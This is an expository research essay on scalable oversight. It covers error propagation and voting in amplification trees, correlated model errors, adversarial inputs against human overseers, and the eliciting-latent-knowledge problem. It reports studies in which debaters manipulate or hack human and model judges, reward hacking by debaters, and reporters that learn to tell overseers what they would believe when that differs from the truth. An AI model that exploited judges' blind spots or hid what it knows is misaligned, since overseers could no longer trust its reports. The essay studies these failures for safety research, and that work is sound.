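Take a tree in which every question has ten subquestions, with three levels of subquestions below the top. It contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 answers. If each is wrong with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.999¹¹¹¹ ≈ 0.67

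How much this matters depends on what the people higher up do with a wrong answer. In the prime-counting tree, one wrong count makes every total above it wrong unless another error cancels it. If the question is which of 100 cities is best, a mistake about the schools in one of the worst cities probably won't change the answer. Similarly, one mistaken summary may not change the conclusion of a person who goes by the majority of ten studies.

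Let c be the probability that one wrong subanswer makes the answer above it wrong. An error three levels down then reaches the top with probability c³, but there are 1,000 answers at that level. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of a wrong answer at the top is roughly:

| Probability that an error passes up one level (c) | Three levels | Six levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 11% |
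| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The critical value is one divided by the number of subquestions, here 0.1. Below it, the errors die out faster than the tree widens, so extra depth adds almost nothing. Above it, the chance of failure grows with every level. (The Lipschitz constant K in doubly-efficient debate measures something similar.)

The value of c also depends on the kind of error. A reader may notice an arithmetic slip because the result looks odd. If the wrong answer comes from a copy that is trying to persuade its reader, c may be close to 1 even for questions where ordinary slips do no harm.

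### Taking a vote on every answer

A standard remedy from computing is to calculate each result three times and take the majority. If each attempt is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³ ≈ 3ε²

For ε = 0.001 this is about three in a million. If we take a vote on each of the tree's 1,111 answers, the tree contains an error about 0.3% of the time but requires three times as many calls.

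The developers have to hold a vote at every answer in the tree. Suppose they instead run the whole tree three times and vote only on the final yes-or-no answers, and any error in a tree makes its final answer wrong. Each tree then fails 67% of the time, so the majority vote is wrong about 75% of the time.

Iterated amplification is harder because errors carry over from one round of training to the next. Suppose training copies the answers perfectly and every error reaches the top. One round with voting then changes the error rate from ε to about 1,111 × 3ε², or 3,333ε², so errors shrink only if ε starts below about 0.0003. If ε starts at 0.0002, it falls to 0.00013 and then to 0.00006. If it starts at 0.001, it rises to 0.0033 and then to 0.036, and in the next round the tree almost certainly fails. Voting can therefore make a single tree reliable enough to use while errors still grow from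 round to round.

### Christiano's approval vote

Christiano used the term "reliability amplification" for the general goal of using a procedure that usually works to build one that works much more often. He thought a plain majority vote was not enough, because many questions have more than one good answer. If three copies each write a different but sensible plan for the transit project, no plan has a majority.

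In Christiano's scheme, three copies talk for a while and each proposes an answer. Each copy then approves as many proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. Christiano assumed that each copy is an adversary with probability ε and well-meaning otherwise. The chance of two or more adversaries is about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore. The interesting case is one adversary and two well-meaning copies, which has a probability of about 3ε.

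If the well-meaning copies can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the system picks the bad one a third of the time, and the overall chance of failure is still ε. If they reject it with probability q and otherwise leave the choice to chance, the failure rate falls to about ε(1 − q). On the 1,111-answer tree with ε = 0.001, this gives:

| Chance of rejecting a bad proposal (q) | Chance of a bad answer somewhere in the tree |
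|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.3% |

Christiano hoped that any real ability to recognise bad proposals would be enough, because the system can repeat the procedure. He also described a case in which nothing can work. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, each copy picks one of the hundred at random, and the copies with good answers cannot recognise each other. The bad answer then looks like all the others, and its probability stays at 1%.

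Voting also causes trouble when there is a series of decisions. Three copies may each have a sensible plan for building a transit line, and the vote on the first step in effect selects one of the plans. If the copy that wrote it later fails, the other two may not understand the plan well enough to continue. Christiano answered that the copies would have to agree on a plan that any of them could carry out. Ordinary redundant computation doesn't have this problem, because every machine runs the same program.

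The scheme also needs copies of roughly equal ability. An adversary much cleverer than the other two could propose a plan with a flaw too subtle for them to see, or cast the deciding vote for the more dangerous of their two proposals. Arguing also takes time that the copies could spend thinking about the question. So voting makes the system more reliable but less capable, while splitting questions does the reverse.

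Christiano expressed the condition for making progress as a ratio. If splitting raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the error rate by R′, while voting lowers capability by Δ and divides the error rate by R, then the combination gains capability at a constant error rate if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, suppose one round of splitting adds one unit of capability and makes errors ten times as common, while one round of voting removes half a unit and makes errors a hundred times rarer. Two rounds of splitting followed by one of voting leave the error rate unchanged and add 1.5 units of capability. Christiano considered it plausible, though far from certain, that real procedures would meet the condition. He added that the person's own reliability and that of the training process limit how far the error rate can fall.

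### Errors that the copies share

The formula 3ε² assumes that the three attempts fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of the errors are mistakes that every copy makes on the same question. With ε = 0.001, each vote then has a probability of about 0.0001 of being wrong, nearly all of it from the shared mistakes. The tree contains an error 11% of the time, more than thirty times as often as with independent errors. If all the errors are shared, voting does not help, and the tree again contains an error 67% of the time.

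Sampling Ĥ three times doesn't prevent this, even though each sample is a fresh random draw. Over many samples, the majority goes to the answer Ĥ gives the highest probability. If Ĥ gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.3, a majority vote among three samples lowers the chance that it wins to 0.22. At 0.6, the vote raises that chance to 0.65, and a larger vote raises it further. A commenter on Christiano's proposal objected that voting helps only where failure is already unlikely and makes things worse on any question where most copies fail.

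Voting also removes variation in H's own answers. If H would choose design A 60% of the time and design B 40% of the time, a very large vote among exact copies of H almost always chooses A. For questions of taste, a tree with voting therefore differs from HCH even when the predictor is perfect.

*Odds Law* (2026) states the limit of voting as a theorem. Let S stand for everything that the voters have in common, such as the question and the model's weights, and let p(S) be the probability that one voter is right given S. As the number of voters grows,

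P(majority wrong) → P(p(S) < ½)

This limit is the share of cases in which the shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also converts a correlation γ between the voters' errors into an equivalent number of independent voters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

This never exceeds 1/γ, however large n becomes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses the same formula, and in its example eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones. It then tests a natural remedy on competition mathematics, which is to tell the voters to use different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. It concludes that this doesn't work.

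Correlation does not always leave a floor on the error rate. If the shared circumstances never push the voters' chance of being right below one half, more votes still lead to the right answer, only more slowly. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that any positive correlation leaves a floor, but in a model where the shared influence follows a bell curve, so it can be large enough to mislead most of the voters.

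### When the vote itself can go wrong

In Christiano's scheme, fallible copies also do the voting, so combining the answers can introduce new errors. The mathematician John von Neumann studied a similar problem in 1952 for circuits made of unreliable parts. A majority gate takes three yes-or-no inputs and should output whichever value occurs at least twice, but with probability ε it outputs the opposite. If each input is independently wrong with probability a, then the output is wrong with probability

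(1 − ε)(3a² − 2a³) + ε(1 − 3a² + 2a³)

With ε = 0.1 and a = 0.3, the output is wrong 27% of the time, so the gate makes a small improvement. Repeated voting can lower the error rate only to about 15%. With ε = 0.2 and the same a, the output is wrong 33% of the time. Once ε reaches 1/6, the output is less reliable than the inputs for every a below ½.

Other kinds of three-input gate cannot get around this limit. As Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, recount, Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved in 1991 that tree-shaped circuits of noisy three-input gates can compute everything reliably if ε is below 1/6, and cannot if it is 1/6 or more. Evans and Schulman extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs k. The limit is

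½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2))

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n. It is 0.167 for three inputs, 0.233 for five and 0.271 for seven.

An error rate of 0.1% per answer is well below this limit, but the theorem may not apply to a predicted tree. It assumes that gates fail independently, and the gates in the tree are all calls to the same Ĥ.

### A million steps without an error

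The most striking success of voting is MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) present in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, in which the player moves the whole stack from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

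Each call to the language model GPT-4.1-mini produced a single move. The prompt contained the positions of the disks, the previous move and a rule for finding the next one. The system kept asking for the same move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

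pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of one in a thousand and no voting, a run would contain about a thousand wrong moves. Voting with k = 3 lowers the chance of any wrong move in the whole run to about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need little more computation per step.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Meyerson and colleagues tested. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice, but the full run showed some correlation. If every move had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. These double errors were much more common when the limit on response length was high and a program repaired badly formatted responses. MAKER therefore discarded responses that were very long or badly formatted, which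 reduced the double errors.

One move still took 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong responses for this move, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one and moved the wrong disk. The responses described the resulting position differently, so their votes counted toward different answers. MAKER chose the right move, but Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long process fail.

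Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping, and the solution with n pieces on each side takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They also gave the model the right strategy and asked for one move per call, with the same three-vote lead. For the model o4-mini, the share of puzzles solved was:

| Pieces on each side | Moves | Single calls | With voting | With lookahead |
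|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting helped with the smallest of these puzzles and failed completely on the largest, which has fewer than 200 moves. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. If a single call gets a move right 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes gets it right 23% of the time, and voting until one leads by ten gets it right less than 2% of the time.

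Hard moves were a bigger obstacle than length. With GPT-5.2, voting solved none of the puzzles with 15 pieces on each side but 96% of those with 16, because the hard moves happened to occur in the smaller puzzle. Which moves were hard also varied by model.

The last column shows a partial remedy. When several samples disagree about a move, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. The hard move then appears at the start of one sequence and in the middle of another, where the model often gets it right. This makes the steps less isolated from each other. For a consultation tree, the result suggests that asking a question in a different context can help more than asking the same question again.

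Both puzzles are easier to check than most questions a consultation tree would handle, because every move has exactly one right answer. The researchers also supplied the method. Meyerson and colagues tried another version in which the model splits the task itself and votes on how to split it. This version multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and solved 95% of the six-digit problems. Nobody has reported a comparable test on questions such as what the largest risks in a transit plan are, where two good answers seldom match word for word.

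### How similar the mistakes of language models are

If copies of one model share their mistakes, developers could take votes among different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much this might help by comparing the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models in one set, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models in another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

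A vote among different models can therefore do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them, but when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among runs of one model can also do worse than a single run. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), the majority of three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4 on questions about videos, compared with 78.5 for an ordinary single call. The three runs often misread a scene in the same way.

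*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied models in a role closer to that of Ĥ, judging which of two responses people would prefer. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, little better than one of them alone. On a second set of examples, about safety, their average accuracy was 71% and their majority's was 68%.

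Training a second copy of the same predictor would probably add little. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in the random seed, and the judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models.

These correlations would undo most of the benefit of voting in the 1,111-answer tree. If two attempts at a yes-or-no question are each wrong with probability ε and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability ε² + ρε(1 − ε). A majority of three is wrong at least that often. With ε = 0.001, the chance of an error somewhere in the tree is:

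| Correlation between errors | Chance of an error in the tree with voting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.21 | at least 21% |
| 0.56 | at least 46% |
| 1 | 67% |

The calculation is only a rough guide, because the judges were wrong far more often than once in a thousand answers. A very accurate predictor's rare mistakes might be more or less correlated than the judges' mistakes were. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that models are wrong less often when they reason through a problem before answering, but that their remaining errors fall more often on the same wrong answer. The paper did not find that this measurably reduced the benefit of voting.

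Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent but doesn't necessarily improve their verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five weaker ones, the group was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90%. The three strongest judges alone did better, at 93.3%.

They recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which judges fail together, and choosing the voting rule accordingly. In a consultation tree, the trusted answers would have to come from H, including on questions where the copies agree.

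## Questions and arguments that mislead people and their predictors

Voting helps against random errors, but it doesn't help when a question misleads every copy in the same way. A large tree has many chances to produce such a question.

Sometimes H itself answers badly. Suppose that in the transit tree H has to judge a consultant's argument that the tunnels carry no flood risk. The argument is wrong, but persuasive enough that nine in ten careful readers would accept it. A perfect predictor also accepts it nine times in ten. Its total variation distance from H is zero, and the ideal tree makes the same mistake, so better prediction would not help.

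In other cases H would answer well but Ĥ does not. Suppose an error lower in the tree produces the question "Line A costs minus €4 million and line B costs €90 million. Which is cheaper?" A person would see that the first figure must be a mistake and ask for it again. Ĥ was trained on thousands of sensible comparisons in which the smaller number was always the right choice, so it picks line A. More human answers would help here, but only if they cover questions like this one.

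A low error rate on ordinary questions gives little protection against either problem. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those they receive once debaters have learned to play well. If people misjudge one ordinary question in a thousand, trained debaters might steer every debate towards questions of that kind, and the judge could then be wrong nearly every time. Developers can run the debaters to see which questions they produce, but don't necessarily know the distribution of ordinary questions.

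### Making bad questions hard to find

Christiano defined an "attack" as an input that makes a person consistently behave badly, and "security amplification" as the problem of combining copies of a person into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. He proposed measuring security by how hard it is to find an attack, because an attack that nobody could find in a realistic amount of time does little harm in practice.

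To make "difficulty" precise, imagine asking a well-meaning person to write down a question at random. Let μ(Q) be the probability that they write question Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

A question of complexity 20 turns up about once in a million tries, and each further bit makes it half as likely. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and let k₀ be the level below which questions are too simple to split. Christiano's argument runs as follows:

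1. The group splits every question above k₀ into simpler questions.
2. If k₀ is below k_A, the group can continue until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack.
3. No copy then reads anything that could mislead it, so an attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on one person.
4. A group made of such groups is harder still to attack, and so on.

The argument fails if a subquestion can be as complex as the question it came from. Christiano dealt with this through the choice of μ. Half the time, the person picks a random question and then takes a random subquestion that comes up in answering it. A subquestion such as "When did the permit expire?" could come up under many different questions and gains probability from each. If every question has N subquestions and Q₁, Q₂ and so on all lead to Q′, then

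μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

Suppose N is 16 and 1,024 questions of complexity 40 lead to the question about the permit. Its probability is at least 1,024 × 2⁻⁴⁰ ÷ 32 = 2⁻³⁵, so its complexity is at most 35. If only one question leads to it, the formula guarantees only that its complexity is at most 45, so it may be no simpler than the original. With 16 subquestions, each has to leave out about five bits of information about the original for the formula to guarantee that it is simpler. Christiano did not think this was the right definition of complexity and hoped for a better one.

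People can partly test whether simple questions are safe. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds could produce about two million a year. Christiano guessed that people trying to find attacks would succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as people writing at random, so he thought a team could cover the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) containing no attack, but quite unsafe relying on the same for 10³⁰ (about 100 bits).

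Copies can handle a question without any of them reading all of it if they use pointers, the labels in Ought's taxonomy. If a certain phrase makes anyone who reads it behave badly, one copy can receive a message about "the sentence with the list of words [x]", where [x] is a pointer to the list, and ask other copies about single words. Together they can work out what the sentence means without any of them reading the phrase. They can also vary their own wording at random, which gives the author of the sentence less control over what they read.

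A wrong but convincing argument is harder to guard against, because somebody eventually has to judge it. One copy might judge only whether a labelled conclusion follows from two labelled premises, while another reviews the record of such judgements. This would expose an argument that stops being convincing once people see how it convinced them, but not one that remained convincing at every level of review. Christiano found it hard to think of a plainly wrong argument of the second kind, and wasn't sure it would count as a flaw. He later added that this way of splitting questions cannot provide security on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible.

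Even complete success would remove only the weaknesses that come from H. For example, if training has taught Ĥ to pick the smaller number regardless of what the numbers mean, developers have to find and fix that separately.

A group of copies can also go wrong even if each copy is corrigible, meaning that it helps its overseers notice and correct mistakes. One copy might ask what the user wants, receive a description of the user's values, and then ask which action is best according to that description. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they produce a system that pursues a fixed description of the user's values and has no reason to accept corrections. Christiano thought that the people in the tree would need to understand this danger in advance, and that researchers did not yet understand it well enough.

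### How little each copy can see

Low-bandwidth oversight is a version of the tree in which each copy sees very little information at a time. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are a million possible two-word messages, a billion three-word messages and 10³⁰ ten-word messages. A team could examine every two-word message and its answer, but could never do so for ten-word messages.

The restriction makes the tree less capable. A person who has learned French from examples may translate a sentence well without being able to explain how. If each copy sees only a word or two, no copy can use this skill, and the translation gets worse. Christiano expected that after enough rounds the tree might contain no knowledge of French, and its only answer would be to suggest consulting a dictionary. In effect, the tree would consist of copies of a person who can answer only the billion or so most common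 questions.

Christiano could accept this loss if the tree could still learn French from dictionaries and other outside evidence. That depends on whether enough copies of the impoverished person could eventually reason about anything or would get stuck at some level, and nobody knows which. Ought's film-review experiment gives some reason to doubt that they could avoid getting stuck, because judges who saw one step at a time often failed to notice that necessary evidence was missing.

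Another proposal fixes the answers to small questions in advance. A research team writes down 100 million questions that it believes cover all human reasoning. For each one, it writes the subquestions to ask and a short program that combines their answers. At five minutes per question, this would take one person more than 4,000 working years. A computer could then run the tree from this lookup table without consulting a person, so there would be no human answers for Ĥ to predict.

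If the table is too large to write, the team can instead write an overseer's manual on how to split questions safely, and train people to follow it. A trained person then serves as a compressed version of the table, much as a translator can take the place of an impossibly long list of English sentences and their German translations. The manual should also make Ĥ's task easier, because developers could train and test Ĥ on the limited range of questions that the manual allows.

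The case for the safety of both versions depends on the team's preparation. Their supporters think good intentions are not enough, because a well-meaning person who sees one small question for a few minutes could hand control to an unsafe process without realising it.

The main objection is that these versions give up what made human judgement attractive, which is that people can often cope with problems nobody foresaw. If people only apply prepared answers, researchers again have to notice and solve every important problem of reasoning before they build the system. Supporters partly accept this, but reply that a person with a manual can still understand a question with a typing error, and that a table can include misspelled versions of its questions and a thousand or so checks for signs of trouble. A table can also be much longer than a formal theory of reasoning, so it can deal with many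 cases one by one. But someone who sees three words at a time has few chances to notice anything unexpected, so the more a team restricts what people see, the more it has to foresee.

### Messages that spread whether or not they are true

Critics of HCH point out that a harmful message could also originate inside the tree. A copy of the human far below the top might drop its task and reply that the person who asked the original question urgently needs to know something, and give an argument. If the copy that receives this finds the argument compelling, it passes the message up. A very large tree would contain many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be those that people were most inclined to pass on.

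The ten-level tree that cousin_it proposed has a billion people at the bottom. If one in a million of them writes such a message, there are 1,000 messages, and each reaches the top only if nine readers in a row pass it on. If half of readers would pass a message on, its chance of reaching the top is 1 in 512. If nine in ten would, the chance is 39%, about 200 times as high. Being true improves a message's chances only if it makes readers more willing to pass the message on.

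Critics add that this selection would occur even if every copy meant well. A person who believes a conclusion may leave out contrary evidence without thinking, which makes the message more convincing to the next reader.

Supporters answer that the tree has no shortage of labour, so the copies could spend 90% or even 99% of it on monitoring each other and improving their methods. Critics respond that the copies would have to design this monitoring themselves, which seems about as hard as making AI safe in the first place.

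Another suggestion is to let the people in the tree run experiments, so that tests can expose false claims. One critic agreed that this would make him much more optimistic. He also doubted that persuasive messages would seriously impair a tree of people who knew to watch for them, though he wasn't confident. He suspected that most people overestimate how well a society of their own copies would work. Christiano thought that security and reliability amplification could probably contain the problem, but said that the tools to analyse it were missing.

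The rates in the example are invented, and nobody has run a tree large enough to measure the real ones. In a predicted tree, only Ĥ determines whether a message is passed on, so a strange piece of text that Ĥ repeats because of a quirk of its training could spread to the top even if no person would have passed it on.

### Human judges and manipulative debaters

Experiments can measure how far a single debate persuades people of something false. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used four detective stories with known solutions. Two language models argued before a human judge, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: building the case around facts from the opening, adding logical fallacies, using professional-sounding jargon, or making the arguments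 longer than necessary. They did this equally often for the correct and incorrect sides.

The researchers used six language models to screen the rewritten debates, and kept a debate only if the rewrite moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and moved none away. The final set contained 64 manipulated debates and four originals, and 369 people each judged one debate.

The manipulations shifted people's verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of them. Speaking order had a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

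People were poor at noticing the manipulation. They reported bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the originals. The 30% who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others (48% versus 63%). But they were no better at finding the culprit, since the manipulated side was as likely to be right as wrong. Experience with debates or detective stories did not protect people from the manipulation.

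Of the judges who explained their verdicts in writing, 196 had seen a manipulated debate. Eight of them relied on contradictions in a story or in testimony, and two of those eight sided with the manipulated debater, compared with 119 of the other 188 (63%). If the eight had been as easy to sway as the rest, a result this low would occur about 3% of the time. However, Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of reasoning, and everyone who cited a contradiction had judged the same story, the easiest of the four. The finding is therefore weak evidence that training people to look for contradictions would help, though it is a reason to test this.

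A judge can also be biased before the arguments begin. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first of two experiments, 192 people questioned a model about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The model's initial answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a very short debate.

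Those arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but they made people less deferential to the model. On average, someone who started undecided would have ended up 83% confident in the model's answer without the arguments and 74% confident with them. People who had read both sides were also right more often when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Contradictions also helped people here. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had gotten the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together by asking in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that these methods would not work against a model that deceives competently or whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

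In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to check. The suggestions didn't help, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. More time and outside sources therefore don't necessarily correct a judge who starts out trusting the model.

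### Juries and shared blind spots

Debaters trained to win have a reason to look for such weaknesses. Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that these debaters can steer a debate towards the judge's blind spots, a problem he and his co-authors call "judge hacking". He proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify biases the jurors share.

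The Condorcet jury theorem, the classical result behind juries, assumes two options and independent, equally competent jurors who are each more likely to be right than wrong (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026). If each of 101 such jurors is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a debater finds an argument that lowers each juror's probability to 0.4, voting makes a wrong answer more likely, as it does among copies that are usually wrong, and the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

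Jurors with different weaknesses are harder to manipulate, though it is still possible. Suppose jargon sways only the first of three jurors, length sways only the second, and speaking order sways only the third. A dishonest debater who uses one of these tricks wins one vote and loses the debate, but one who combines two tricks would still win.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested juries of people and of models. Combining people's votes after a debate gave the most accurate human verdicts, while letting them discuss the debate made no difference. The researchers instructed some model judges to hold a true belief and others a false one, then had panels of seven discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave in 16.5% of the time if they were right and 8.6% if they were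 wrong. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion among identical copies therefore tended to spread the wrong answer, as critics of HCH fear, though the experimenters had introduced that answer themselves.

UK AISI's post on systematic errors describes a debate protocol meant to tolerate human mistakes. It assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, may replace H's answers on any set of questions up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every such replacement.

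For example, if there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, Bob can replace ten answers. If Alice's argument depends on one question, Bob replaces that answer and wins. If she needs a majority of 60 judgements and has 45, she still has a majority of 35 after Bob replaces ten.

In the comments, a reader objected that the questions relevant to a claim are usually a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to replace every answer that matters. The reader also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time could check some human answers, or developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. The second method would set ε by how much caution the system can tolerate while still being useful, which may be less caution than safety requires. The guarantee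 also depends on measuring ε over the questions that debates produce. UK AISI's *an alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a separate condition for debate to work.

### What a predictor of the verdicts inherits

A model trained to predict the verdicts in Liu and colleagues' study would also learn the biases in them. Suppose two debaters are evenly matched until one uses a manipulation that raises its share of the verdicts to 58.6%. A predictor that still gave each side a 50% chance of winning would have a higher log loss than one that learned the manipulation's effect, so ordinary training favors the biased prediction.

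If developers then take the majority of 101 samples from an accurate predictor, the side the manipulation favors wins about 96% of the time, as it would in a majority vote of 101 people from the same population. A debater trained against either majority vote would quickly learn to use the manipulation in every debate, whether or not it was arguing for the truth.

Ĥ's errors also depend on whose verdicts it learns from. If it learns from one person who always falls for jargon, every sample repeats that mistake. If it learns from many people and jargon sways a third of them, only about a third of its samples should repeat the mistake, so the majority can still be right. Extra samples add little when they share the model's mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), replacing one copy of a small language model with a jury of five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to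 48.2%.

Training only on verdicts from people who noticed the manipulation would not obviously produce a better judge, because those people were no more accurate than the rest. Developers could remove a bias by showing judges each debate without the jargon or padding, then training Ĥ to give the same verdict on the original. This works only for biases that somebody has already identified.

Liu and colleagues instructed their debaters to manipulate the judge, so their study doesn't show how often training alone would produce this behaviour. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained debaters with a weaker model as judge, concludes that with current methods, debaters exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this in its experiments, but also left the honest critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Similarly,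 a copy in a low-bandwidth tree may see too little of a question to answer it well.

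## What an accurate predictor may have learned

A model that predicts the verdicts in Liu and colleagues' study must have learned which arguments fool people. It may recognise an argument as false and still predict, correctly, that the judge will accept it. That is the right behaviour for Ĥ, which stands in for the person, but it would be wrong for X, the model that answers the questions in iterated amplification. If X has learned something that its human teachers don't know, training on their answers may teach it to leave that out of its own.

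### A diamond and a camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. A model receives the camera's recent video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted video because the actions are too complicated for them to follow. One sequence might let a thief steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera to show a film of it still in place. The predicted video would look perfect, but the model must have accounted for the screen somewhere in its calculations to predict this video.

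The developers therefore train a "reporter", a second output that uses the same internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases, in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The **direct translator** finds out where the model takes the diamond to be and puts that into human terms. If the model keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag".
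- The **human simulator** uses only the video and the actions. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

| Case | Person | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| The screen goes up between two frames, and a thief takes it | Yes | No | Yes |

The developers can train on the first two cases, where the reporters agree. Adding the third would reward the human simulator, because people would label it "yes".

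Even a few such labels strongly favour the simulator over the translator. Suppose people answer 1,000 training questions and get ten wrong in a predictable way. A translator that assumes a 1% error rate but does not predict which answers are wrong has a total log loss of about 56. A simulator that predicts every answer has a loss near zero. A learner that weights models by how well they predict the answers would favour the simulator by a factor of e⁵⁶, or about 2 × 10²⁴. Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator would not help, because the human simulator is the correct model of the person.

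The system also searches for plans that the reporter approves. If ten plans in a million protect the diamond and a thousand only appear to, a human simulator approves all 1,010, and a plan picked at random from these has a 99% chance of failing.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this worry as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward however its environment changes. An evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent ends up giving the evaluator's answers, including the wrong ones.

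The risk remains even if every training label is correct. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes in training. A model could learn to predict whether the code is correct, or whether the engineer would call it correct. These predictions differ only when the code has a bug that the engineer cannot find. By the second theorem, a training method may produce either model if it does not favor some robustly capable agents over others.

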